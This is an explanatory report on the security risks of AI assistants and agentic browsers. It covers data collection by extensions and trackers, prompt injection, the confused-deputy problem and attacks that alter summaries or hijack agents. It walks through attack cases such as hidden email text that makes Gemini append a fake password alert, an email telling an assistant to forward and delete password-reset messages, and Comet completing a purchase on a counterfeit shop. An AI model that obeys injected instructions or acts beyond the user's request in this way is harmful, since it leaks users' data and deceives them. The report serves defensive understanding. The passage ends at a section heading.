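# Security risks of AI assistants that collect usage data, alter messages and act in logged-in accounts

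## What powers does an AI assistant gain when it stands between a person and their accounts?

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, through which a person uses a language model. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The first assistants did little more than answer questions in a chat window. As of December 2026, many also search the user's mail, see the web pages the user has open, redraft messages, fill in forms and buy things. An assistant is an agent if it repeatedly reads its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out through software tools.

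An assistant that stands between a person and their accounts can collect data, alter messages and act as the user. Each power threatens a different property that account security is meant to protect. Collecting data threatens confidentiality, the principle that only people the user has chosen should be able to read the user's mail, files and pages. Altering messages threatens integrity, the principle that a text should reach its reader as its writer left it. Acting as the user threatens authorization, the principle that something should happen in an account only when someone entitled to order it has done so.

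An assistant can collect data through ordinary browser permissions. Codex, an OpenAI agent, operates Chrome through an extension. When a user installs it, Chrome may ask for permissions that include reading and changing all data on all websites and reading the browsing history of every device on which the user has signed in, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. OpenAI says it keeps no separate complete record of what the agent does in Chrome and stores only what enters the agent's working context, such as page text, screenshots and summaries. That is still a lot of data, because the agent works by reading pages. Mac users can also turn on Computer History, which is off by default and lets ChatGPT recall earlier activity in apps and websites they choose, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

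Altered text is harder to notice. When an assistant drafts a reply, shortens an email thread or summarizes a page, the reader sees the assistant's wording instead of the writer's. People ask for summaries to avoid reading the original, so a missing condition or a changed account number may go undetected until someone compares the two texts.

The power to act is the newest of these and has grown quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic extended its browser agent to every paid plan (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). The agent reads and types text, clicks links, moves between pages and fills in forms, using the user's existing logins. It can now act without the user approving each action, though an automatic classifier checks every action first.

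### One step of an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment on the clinic's website. The code around the language model, which engineers call the harness, does all the fetching and clicking, so the model has no direct contact with the site. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together.

The harness first converts the page into text, images or both for the model. To produce text, it uses the browser's internal tree of page elements, or the simplified version that browsers build for screen readers, and numbers each element. For images, it can use screenshots. OpenAI's agent works from screenshots of a browser window, according to the company's help page *ChatGPT agent*.

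The harness then assembles the model's input, which typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far, and the page. The model returns text, which might be a command to click element 1582 if it worked from numbered elements, or to click at a set of screen coordinates if it worked from a screenshot. The harness performs the click and captures the changed page, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a command.

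When the assistant clicks the button, the browser sends a request to the clinic's website and attaches the user's credentials, as it would if the user had clicked. Nothing in those credentials shows whether a person or a program chose the button.

An assistant can reach email more directly through a connector, which lets it read or change data in another service without clicking through a web page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 27 October 2026 announce a connector for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar that lets ChatGPT find emails, check a schedule and update events. The harness requests messages from the mail service and places their text in the model's input. The model outputs an operation, such as changing the time of an event, and the harness sends it to the service.

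Private data travels further when an assistant handles a page than when a person reads it alone. An agentic browser is a web browser, or an extension to one, whose agent can read pages and may act on them. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, divides such a browser into four zones of trust: the chat and its history on the user's machine, the servers that run the model, the individual websites, and the wider internet. Each website is a separate zone with its own private data. In a single step, the agent can carry text from a bank's page into the chat and on to the model provider's servers. In the next step, it can carry something derived from that text to a different website.

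### Sessions, cookies and access tokens

Websites handle each request from a browser separately, so a site needs some way to recognize a person who has already logged in. After login, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that usually contains a long random identifier. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the site treats those requests as the user's, which creates a logged-in session.

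A site checks the password and the second factor, such as a code from a phone, at the start of a session. After that, the cookie is enough to enter the account without either of them, as Notebookcheck points out. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told users of Atlas, a browser it has since closed, to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data.

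Keeping passwords away from the model gives only limited protection, because the cookies left by a login let the agent act in the account. When a task needs a login, ChatGPT agent pauses and hands its browser to the user, and OpenAI captures no screenshots while the user types, so the password stays out of the model's input. But the cookies persist across sessions until the user clears them.

Connectors generally use a different credential, the access token. After the user consents, the service issues a token to the connector, which sends it with each request in place of a password. The token's scope lists what it permits, so a token might allow the connector to read a calendar but not send mail. The user can normally revoke the token without changing the password. A session cookie has no such list, so a browser that holds the cookie can usually do whatever the user can do on that site.

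However, scopes limit the kinds of action an assistant can take but not the purposes it takes them for. A token that lets an assistant read mail to find a flight confirmation also lets it read a password-reset message in the same inbox.

### The rule that keeps websites apart

A person may be logged in to a bank, an employer's site and a dozen shops in the same browser when they open a page written by a criminal. The browser's same-origin policy keeps that page out of the bank account by stopping one website's code from reading another website's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so for most purposes it means "this website".

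*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, gives the standard example of a user who has an attacker's site open in one tab and a bank in another. The attacker's code cannot read or change the bank's page, or read the bank's cookies. Even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame (a window within the page), the browser keeps the two from reading each other unless they explicitly allow it.

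The same-origin policy restricts the code that websites supply, but not the user, who can look at two tabs and copy a number from one to the other. An agent works from the user's side of that barrier. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agentic browser can itself automatically carry data between sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who tested seven such browsers at the University of Washington in early 2026, raised a similar concern based on the products' design.

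The boundaries between different parties' content also disappear within a single web page. Iqbal cites measurements in which third parties appear on 92% of pages, and the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 of them. The browser tracks each document's frame and origin, and what each element can do. For example, a link can navigate and a form can submit, but plain text can do neither. A screenshot or text version of the page drops most of this information, so an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button reach the model as two pieces of text.

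Browsers have also relied on a person watching the screen. They ask before a site may use the camera, hold back pop-ups until someone clicks, and show the site's address so that a visitor can notice a wrong one. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers built a counterfeit Walmart shop and told Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser, to order an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet completed the purchase within seconds, entering the user's stored card number and address without checking with anyone.

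### Why text on a page can work as a command

In that test, the shop was fraudulent and the agent failed to detect it. A more general way to misdirect an agent follows from how a model receives its input.

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A database, for example, runs commands in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. Parameterized queries reliably prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

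Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The model may follow that sentence as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

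In prompt injection, a model treats untrusted content as instructions. Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone other than the user or the product's developer can write, so the attack arrives in a web page, an email or a document. Specialists often call this form "indirect" prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) separates it from jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to break its own rules. Prompt injection harms users even when they have only asked for a summary, whereas jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor.

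Websites' older defenses do not catch injected instructions. Sites that accept comments strip out anything a browser might run as code, because an attacker could otherwise plant a script that acts with the site's authority. Iqbal explains that an injected instruction passes this filter because it is an ordinary sentence with no code in it.

Developers make these attacks less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions, marking the untrusted part of the input, and running detectors over it. David C objects that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in, and that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. This argument establishes that no hard boundary exists, but not how good a learned one could become. The standard in security is unusually high. Willison calls stopping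 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. OpenAI, in a statement that Iqbal quotes, considers the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### The confused deputy

The sentence injected into the CV did not need access to the recruiter's accounts to work. An injected sentence is much more dangerous when the model's output controls a harness that is logged in to someone's accounts. Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, a term coined long before language models.

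Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language. The staff therefore gave it permission to write to files in SYSX, the system directory that held both the statistics file and the company's billing records.

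A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then looks for the faulty line of code and cannot find one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. Barring the compiler from putting debugging output in SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and blocking only the billing file's name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license from Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A program that holds one party's authority and can be misused in this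 way by another party is called a confused deputy.

At Tymshare, the person giving the command was the one who misused the compiler's license. With an AI agent, an honest user supplies the authority, and a stranger misuses it through text in a page or message that the agent reads. For example, if an agent reads a hotel review while signed in to the user's email account, text in the review can lead it to send mail from that account.

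Hardy's solution was to give the program a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the debugging output, but cannot pass one for the billing file without having the right to write to that file. This works because the compiler's programmers know which part of the code writes statistics and which part writes for the customer. But a language model's command to click a button looks the same whether the user's request or a line in a review led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should restrict what a misled model can do rather than wait for one that cannot be misled.

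### What an attacker needs in order to steal data

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

Products can easily meet these conditions. A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Willison imagines an email that asks the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails and then delete them from the inbox. An assistant that can send mail can send private data to an attacker. Without that permission, it may still be able to leak data by loading a web image, because the address it requests from the server can contain stolen text. A link that the user clicks can leak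 data in the same way.

A single connector can create all the conditions for data theft. Willison describes one for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read both private code and public bug reports, which a stranger can file. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can see. He lists more than a dozen assistants in which researchers found routes for theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. This removed one of the conditions for theft but left the model as open to injected instructions as before.

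Nobody can secure a combination of tools on behalf of the user who assembles it. Willison worries most about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into assistants, because it encourages people to mix tools from different makers. A tool that reads private files and one that fetches web pages may each be safe alone but unsafe together, and no single maker is responsible for the pair.

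Willison's test covers only data theft, so an assistant that passes it can still corrupt information or act without authorization. The candidate with the doctored CV doesn't need the assistant to send data out, because the harm is the false score that the recruiter reads. Neither does an attacker who wants an agent to delete a calendar or approve a request.

### The main types of product

How much a successful prompt injection can do depends largely on what reaches the model and whose login the harness uses, both of which vary between assistants.

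| Type | Examples | What the model receives | Credentials behind its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Microsoft 365 Copilot; ChatGPT with iCloud Mail and Calendar | Mail, calendar entries and files from connected services | The user's work account, or access tokens with a scope |
| Browser with a built-in agent | Comet, Dia | Web pages, as text or screenshots | Sessions in that browser |
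| Extension agent | Claude in Chrome, Codex Chrome extension | Pages in the user's regular browser | The user's existing sessions |
| Desktop agent | ChatGPT's Computer Use plugin | The screen contents of apps the user allows | Whatever accounts are open in those apps |
| Cloud browser | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Pages on a remote machine | Sessions the user has opened on that machine |

Extension agents start with the most access to accounts, because they run in a browser where the user has already signed in to many sites. This access is also their selling point, and OpenAI recommends its extension for sites such as Gmail, Salesforce and internal company tools. By default, the agent asks before it uses each new website. Desktop agents can also act outside the browser. On a Mac, ChatGPT's desktop agent needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, which let it read and operate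 ordinary programs. The browser's same-origin policy does not restrict data passing between programs, such as a spreadsheet and a chat window.

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that this browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the user's Chrome profile. An agent there cannot act in an account until the user signs in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the cloud browser also has no access to the tabs, saved passwords or existing logins in the user's own browser. But it can keep working after the user shuts the laptop, so it can continue to use any session opened there while nobody is watching.

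OpenAI launched Atlas, a complete browser with ChatGPT built in, for Mac computers in October 2025 and closed it on 9 August 2026. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes the closure as more a reshuffle than a retreat, because OpenAI moved the agent functions into the desktop app, which has built-in and cloud browsers, and directed people who wanted help inside Chrome to an extension.

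Much of the published security research on agentic browsers dates from before Atlas was withdrawn. The one complete attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated was on Atlas. These results do not automatically apply to its successors, which store cookies differently and ask for approval at different points. But the successors still read pages that strangers wrote and act with the user's logins, which is what made those attacks possible.

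## What do AI assistants record, and who else can obtain it?

Most AI assistants keep a chat history of the user's prompts, the model's replies and any files the user uploads. An assistant in the browser can also take in the text of open pages, the addresses of sites the user visits, words typed into web forms and sometimes screenshots. Providers also log technical data, such as the device type, the time zone and the time of each message.

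Many products have an assistant memory, which stores information from past chats or pages for use in later answers. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories a user has asked a chatbot to keep from memories the provider's software infers from earlier conversations. Inferred memories can include conclusions the user never typed.

Chat records are often more revealing than browsing history. A visit to a health site suggests an interest in an illness, but a chat may contain the symptoms, the medication and why the person is worried.

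### Where someone can copy a prompt

When someone types a medical question into a chatbot's website, any program that can read the page can copy the question from the text box, including extensions the user has installed and scripts the site's owner has embedded. When the user presses Enter, the page's code passes the question to a browser function that sends it to the provider. An extension that has replaced this function gets the question first.

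Some people type prompts into the browser's address bar instead. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes an extension called Perplexity Search that took over address-bar searches. It sent each prompt to a server the attacker controlled, which captured the prompt and redirected the browser to the real Perplexity. The user still got an answer, so they had little reason to notice.

The browser encrypts the prompt before sending it, which hides it from other people on the same Wi-Fi network but not from whoever controls which security certificates the computer trusts. For example, an employer can install its own certificate on staff laptops and run a proxy, a server that decrypts traffic, inspects it and sends it on.

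The provider's server decrypts the prompt, puts it into the model's input and usually saves it in the chat history. Assistants built on another company's model add another server to this path. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) tested ten popular Chrome extension assistants. Nine sent the user's query to the extension maker's server, which then contacted the model, so two companies could hold the same prompt.

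The assistant's reply appears on the page beside the prompt, where scripts and extensions can read both. The site also creates a short title and a unique web address for each conversation, and both often reach outside companies.

### How browser extensions copy chats

Ad blockers and page summarizers need permission to read and change the pages a user visits, and that permission is also enough to copy a chat. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that harmful extensions share these capabilities with password managers and developer tools. A user therefore can't tell from permissions alone whether an extension copies chats.

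Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension that promises private browsing. In December 2025, Koi Security, a company that sells software for vetting extensions, published an analysis of its code. The extension copied chats in four steps:

1. It watched the browser's tabs. When the user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another targeted site, it placed a script written for that site into the page.
2. The script replaced two browser functions, `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`, through which a page exchanges data with its server. The replacements passed the data on, so the chat still worked.
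3. The script picked out the prompts, replies, times and conversation identifiers and handed them to another part of the extension.
4. The extension's background program compressed the data and sent it to Urban VPN's servers.

Encryption does not prevent this method, because the script reads the prompt before the browser encrypts it and the reply after the browser decrypts it. The same-origin policy does not prevent it either, because the browser treats a script running inside the chat page as part of that page.

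Urban VPN began copying chats on 9 July 2025 through an automatic update, so existing users got the change without doing anything. The copying ran whether or not the VPN was connected, and no setting turned it off. Koi Security found the same code in three sister products: another VPN, an ad blocker and a "browser guard". The Chrome and Edge versions of the four products had more than 8 million users in total. That figure comes from the stores' user counts, so it includes people who never opened a targeted chatbot and had no chats copied.

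Two ad blockers, Smart Adblocker (about 80,000 users) and Adblock for Browser (about 10,000), blocked ads but also recorded users' chats on eight AI platforms. They kept up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each reply. The research group MalExt Sentry, which calls the pair PromptSnatcher, uncovered them on 13 June 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*.

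Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) adds that each transmission included a device identifier, the model's name and the user's subscription tier. The operator could add new chatbots to the target list from a remote server without updating the extension. Meta AI was on the remote list but not in the extension's code.

Other extensions skip the network functions and read the conversation from the page. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two of these, one with more than 600,000 users and the other with more than 300,000. They copied messages from ChatGPT and DeepSeek pages, saved the text on the user's computer and sent it out every 30 minutes. They also took the address of every open tab. These addresses can contain search terms, the names of a company's internal systems and sometimes the tokens that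 keep a user logged in, so the theft could expose accounts as well as chats.

An extension called ChatGPT Ad Blocker appeared in March 2026, soon after OpenAI began showing ads to free users. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that it copied the whole chat page and posted it to a private channel on Discord, a messaging service.

Microsoft counted about 900,000 installs of malicious AI-assistant extensions and saw activity from them in more than 20,000 organizations, according to VPN Central's *New “prompt poaching” attack steals AI chats through malicious browser extensions*.

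### Agreement, fine print and theft

The two extensions in the OX Security case imitated a legitimate product from the company AITOPIA that adds a chat sidebar to websites. AITOPIA discloses in its privacy policy that it saves sidebar chats on its own servers. A user who reads the policy and then chats in the sidebar has agreed to the collection in the ordinary sense, because the company receives what the user chose to send it.

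The imitations asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data" and then took users' whole conversations with other companies. Users who clicked yes had not agreed to that, so it was theft. PromptSnatcher's data collection was also theft, because its setup screen offered "Enhanced Protection" without mentioning chats, and its Firefox versions formally declared that they collected no data.

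Urban VPN is harder to classify. Its setup screen mentioned that it processed "ChatAI communication", but presented this as protection for the user. Deep in its privacy policy, the company disclosed that it collected prompts and replies, passed prompts on "for marketing analytics purposes", and shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. Yet in the Chrome store, where people decide whether to install, it declared that it did not sell user data to third parties outside approved uses.

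Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this a grey area, in which a company technically discloses collection that most people would never knowingly accept. That description is generous to the company when applied to users who installed the extension before July 2025. Koi Security found that they never saw the new setup screen, so they had no chance to accept or refuse.

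### What browser assistants collect when they work as designed

Vekaria and colleagues studied ten browser assistants that millions of people had installed, to find out what left the browser when someone used one on a private page. They opened each extension in a fresh Chrome profile and routed its traffic through a proxy that could decrypt it. With each assistant, they visited ten public websites, including Wikipedia and Amazon, and ten private ones, including a university health portal, Gmail and a bank. On each site they asked for a summary of the page and then asked about a detail on it, for a total of 200 experiments.

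Several assistants handled private pages much as they handled public ones. They sent health records to their makers' servers and then answered questions about the patient's history. HARPA AI collected the full page on all 20 sites, although its store listing stated that it did not collect user data. Only Merlin also captured what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax agency's refund page. The assistants did worse on the bank, streaming and dating sites only because they failed to read some hidden parts of those pages.

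In the audit, none of the ten assistants monitored scrolling, clicks or page visits when not in use. However, two, Sider and Copilot: AI Assistant, started up whenever the user ran a web search, so a person could send them data without meaning to ask for help.

Some assistants sent data to outside analytics companies. Merlin sent users' raw questions to Google Analytics, and HARPA AI and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel.

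Two products showed that an assistant can be useful while collecting less data. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to its server, which then fetched the page. The server did not have the user's login, so it could summarize a news story but not see a medical record. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website.

Vekaria and colleagues conclude that some of this collection violated HIPAA and FERPA, the US privacy laws for health and education records. That conclusion is doubtful because HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, and FERPA binds schools, so the laws might not cover a tool that a patient or student installs.

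The team then tested whether the assistants built profiles. They posed as a rich man in his thirties from Southern California who loved horses, revealed one trait at a time, and asked questions such as "Am I rich?" When they revealed the traits through searches, four assistants identified all five and used them to suggest vacation activities, even in a new tab.

A control run weakens part of this result. Even when the team had revealed nothing, Monica and Sider answered that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports, perhaps because the questions gave the answers away. Visiting pages that only hinted at the traits added little to most assistants' profiles. The profiles seem to have come mainly from what the user typed.

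### Trackers on the chatbots' own websites

Chats can also reach outside companies when the user has installed no extension. Many websites embed scripts from Google, Meta and other companies to count visitors and measure which ads bring in customers. These scripts routinely send those companies the title and address of each page. A page title on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot's website gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarizes what the user asked.

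In *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues audited 42 chatbots in May 2026, 17 of them specialized in health, law or education. They submitted test prompts, recorded all outgoing traffic and searched it for the prompts and titles. To find the cause of each leak, they used a modified browser that logs every operation a page's code performs.

Researchers found that 21 chatbots sent conversation titles to tracking companies and nine sent the user's exact words. One test prompt that leaked from a health chatbot described anxiety and trouble sleeping. You.com put each prompt in the page's address, and each prompt appeared in an average of 92 requests to Google.

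Of the 21 chatbots that leaked titles, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracking company, and in 15 cases the same company received both the address and the conversation data. Some sites first converted the email address into a hash, a fixed string of characters computed from it. Hashing gives little anonymity because the same address always produces the same hash, so a company that already has the address can match the two.

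Session replay tools record what appears on a visitor's screen so that the site's designers can review it later. Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service. All three companies named some outside suppliers in their privacy policies but left out Clarity.

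This collection is hidden in the terms, and many chatbot owners may not have noticed it either. Bekos and colleagues think the scripts pick up conversations inadvertently, because site owners installed them with the settings they would use on any other website. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers involved during the study, and TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers warned it. Perplexity stopped using Meta's tracker on 3 April 2026, three days after a class action over it.

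The figures come from free accounts that Bekos and colleagues used from one location in the eastern United States, accepting every cookie request. Sites also change quickly. In April, Jazlan and colleagues saw Claude's site send a keyword from their prompt to Intercom, its customer-support chat provider, in the page title. A month later, Bekos and colleagues did not count Claude among the leaking chatbots. The site may have changed, or the two teams may have searched the traffic differently.

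### When a link is enough to open the chat

The address of a ChatGPT or Claude conversation reveals little, because only the owner can open it unless they share the conversation. LeakyLM, a 2026 study by researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Spain, found that anyone with the link could open a Grok conversation unless the user restricted access, and that chats by people without an account were always public.

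Grok's website also sent these addresses to Google and, if the user accepted optional cookies, to Meta and TikTok. Each company that received an address therefore had a working link to the chat. When a user shared a chat, Grok generated an image of the conversation that anyone with the image's address could open. TikTok's script received that address and some of the message text. Users who later made a conversation private still had to revoke any links they had shared.

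The researchers have no evidence that any tracking company opened a conversation this way. ndurner's critique, also titled *LeakyLM*, argues that the study presents its findings more dramatically than its evidence supports. According to the critique, only Grok and some Perplexity settings exposed what people had written, while ChatGPT and Claude leaked addresses, chat topics and account data. This correction is fair, although a chat topic can be sensitive by itself.

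### Privacy settings and private chats

Providers usually let users switch off memory, delete individual memories and keep their chats out of model training. A temporary or private chat typically combines these controls and also leaves the conversation out of the saved history. All of these controls apply only to the provider's own copy, so they cannot erase a prompt that an extension has already copied or a title that Google has already received.

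Private chats may also reduce tracking, but the evidence conflicts. Jazlan and colleagues tested the seven chatbots in their sample that offered a private mode and saw no chat content or user identity reach an outside company. LeakyLM states that its findings apply "regardless of whether you used private or incognito mode". Jazlan and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they measured private sessions separately and describe the traffic they saw, though they used only one prompt per chatbot. Providers do not promise this benefit, and their notices about private chats cover storage, training and personalization but include little about trackers.

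Refusing optional cookies stops some trackers but not all. On Claude's website, it stopped Meta's tracker and the forwarding of user data to eleven advertising and analytics services. The researchers inferred part of that forwarding from a settings file, because data sent directly between companies' servers bypasses the user's browser. Ad blockers can't stop such transfers for the same reason. Refusing cookies did not stop Claude's site from sending email addresses and chat addresses to Intercom, or Grok's site from sending data to Google Analytics.

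### Store review and employer rules

Google and Microsoft give some extensions a "Featured" badge to show users that the extension has met the store's standards. Google says its staff review each extension before giving it the badge. Seven of the eight Urban VPN listings had the badge, as did the larger of the two extensions in the OX Security case. Google forbids developers to sell user data to data brokers.

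These cases show why reviewers miss data harvesting. Urban VPN added the harvesting in an update, after millions of people had installed the extension. PromptSnatcher's operator kept part of the target list on a remote server, so a reviewer reading the extension's code would not find that part. Both extensions' advertised features were separate from the copying, so testing those features would not have revealed it.

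Extensions are removed from the store late, and removal may not stop them from collecting data. OX Security reported the two extensions to Google on 29 December 2025. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later confirmed that they were no longer in the store. But 7AI, another security vendor, warns in its *CRXfiltrate Threat Brief* that extensions removed from a store can stay installed and keep running. In the campaign it studied, infections lasted more than 16 months after public disclosure.

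According to 7AI, employers can reliably remove such extensions from their computers only with central management tools. The same tools can enforce an allowlist, which blocks every extension the employer hasn't approved. An allowlist would have kept a fake ChatGPT sidebar off a work laptop even while the store was recommending it.

An employer that uses an allowlist needs to review new versions of approved extensions as well as new extensions. If it had approved Urban VPN in June 2025, the July update would have started copying employees' chats under that approval. An allowlist also doesn't affect trackers on the chatbot's website. To limit those, an employer has to choose which chatbots its staff may use and check what data the chatbots' websites send out.

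## How can an assistant be made to change what people send and read?

Chat-harvesting extensions copy a conversation without changing it. Changing the words can do more harm, because users act on what an assistant tells them and recipients act on what it sends. Such an attack on integrity can succeed without any private data leaving the account.

Published severity ratings score damage to integrity (altered data) separately from loss of confidentiality (exposed data). STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a May "tampering" flaw in Copilot that scored 7.5 out of 10, with a high rating for integrity and zero for confidentiality. An attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. STAR Labs' *Outlook Copilot* (2026) lists a July flaw with the same label but a high rating for confidentiality and a low one for integrity. Neither listing records any exploitation.

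An attacker can change the user's request before the model receives it, the answer before the user reads it, a message the assistant sends on the user's behalf, or the memory that shapes later answers.

### Changing the request

An extension that can copy a prompt from a chatbot's text box can usually rewrite it there too. Hackread's *Browser Extensions Can Exploit ChatGPT, Gemini in ‘Man in the Prompt’ Attack* covers such an attack. If a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks which terms are unusual, an extension could add a request to leave out the penalty for moving out early. Training the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content would not help, because the added words arrive as part of the tenant's own message.

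A link can alter a request without a browser extension. Most major assistants accept a prompt written into a web address, so one click can open the assistant with the prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found companies using such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Visitors who clicked expected a summary, but the prompt also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

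In BragJack, an attack that the firm Forever Security disclosed in September 2026, the extension sends the agent its own commands instead of editing the user's words. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that the affected products share a design in which one part of the assistant sits in the browser, where it can see the screen and take actions, and a model on the company's servers directs it. The browser part accepts commands only from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet.

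An extension is not supposed to be able to command the browser part, but it can change web pages. The attack uses that ability in three steps:

1. The user installs an extension with two common permissions. One lets it change web pages, and the other, `declarativeNetRequest`, lets it change the browser's network traffic.
2. The extension uses them to slip its own code into the trusted page.
3. That code sends commands to the browser part, which accepts them as the vendor's.

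Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls the technique "Prompt Forcing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection. In prompt injection, the model also receives the user's request and may follow that instead, whereas BragJack supplies the whole request. In one demonstration, the hijacked agent summarized the user's emails and sent the summary to the attacker.

The extension could control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. It could not control the agent in Chrome itself, but it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. The flaw was worst in Comet, where the extension could also read files, take screenshots and obtain the browsing history. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. Forever Security is the only source for the Comet, Opera Neon and Claude findings, though it says all five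 vendors paid it bounties.

These were demonstrations, and The Hacker News stresses that each needs the attacker's extension to be running already. That condition is not hard to meet. Urban VPN had millions of users when an update made it collect their chats, and a similar update could add commands to an agent.

### False text in a summary

An attacker may need only the victim's email address to alter a summary. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration against Gemini in Google Workspace, Google's office suite. The attacker writes a harmless-looking email and adds an instruction in white or zero-size text, so the recipient sees only blank space there. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini receives the message's underlying code, including the hidden instruction.

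In the demonstration, the instruction was written to look like it came from an administrator. Gemini followed it and ended its summary with a false warning that the user's Gmail password had been compromised, along with a phone number that a criminal would answer in a real attack. The email contained no link or attachment for a filter to catch, and the warning appeared only in Google's summary.

This attack worked in July 2025, even though researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and Google had already published countermeasures. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google said it was strengthening its defenses and had seen no evidence of the attack in real use.

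Hidden text can manipulate an assistant only if it reaches the model. In tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Atlas and Claude's extension read hidden elements on a web page, but Comet, Edge, Firefox, Brave and Gemini in Chrome did not. An assistant that receives only visible text can still follow a visible instruction, such as one placed near the bottom of a long newsletter that the user has asked it to summarize.

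Microsoft's Copilot has had the same weakness. An example from Permiso, a security company, shows a normal summary followed by a false alert about a sign-in from an unknown device and a button to click. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* covers tests in which the outcome depended on where the user asked for the summary. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, was the most likely to repeat the attacker's text. With longer and more realistic emails, some summaries were normal and others contained fragments of the injected instructions, so a few clean summaries are poor evidence that a product is safe.

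*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) reports a much higher attack success rate, 73%, when assistants were asked to summarize pages. It used a program that rewrote its malicious pages in response to earlier attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant took a forbidden action, such as clicking a planted link. The result suggests that asking for a summary exposes an assistant to hostile instructions, but it does not measure how often the summary itself was false.

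An extension can also bypass the model and imitate the assistant. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes an attack in which a malicious extension displays a fake AI sidebar, intercepts the user's questions and manipulates the answers. Researchers made the attack work in Comet and then in Atlas. Improving the real assistant's model would not prevent it, because the extension controls what the user reads.

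### Messages sent in the user's name

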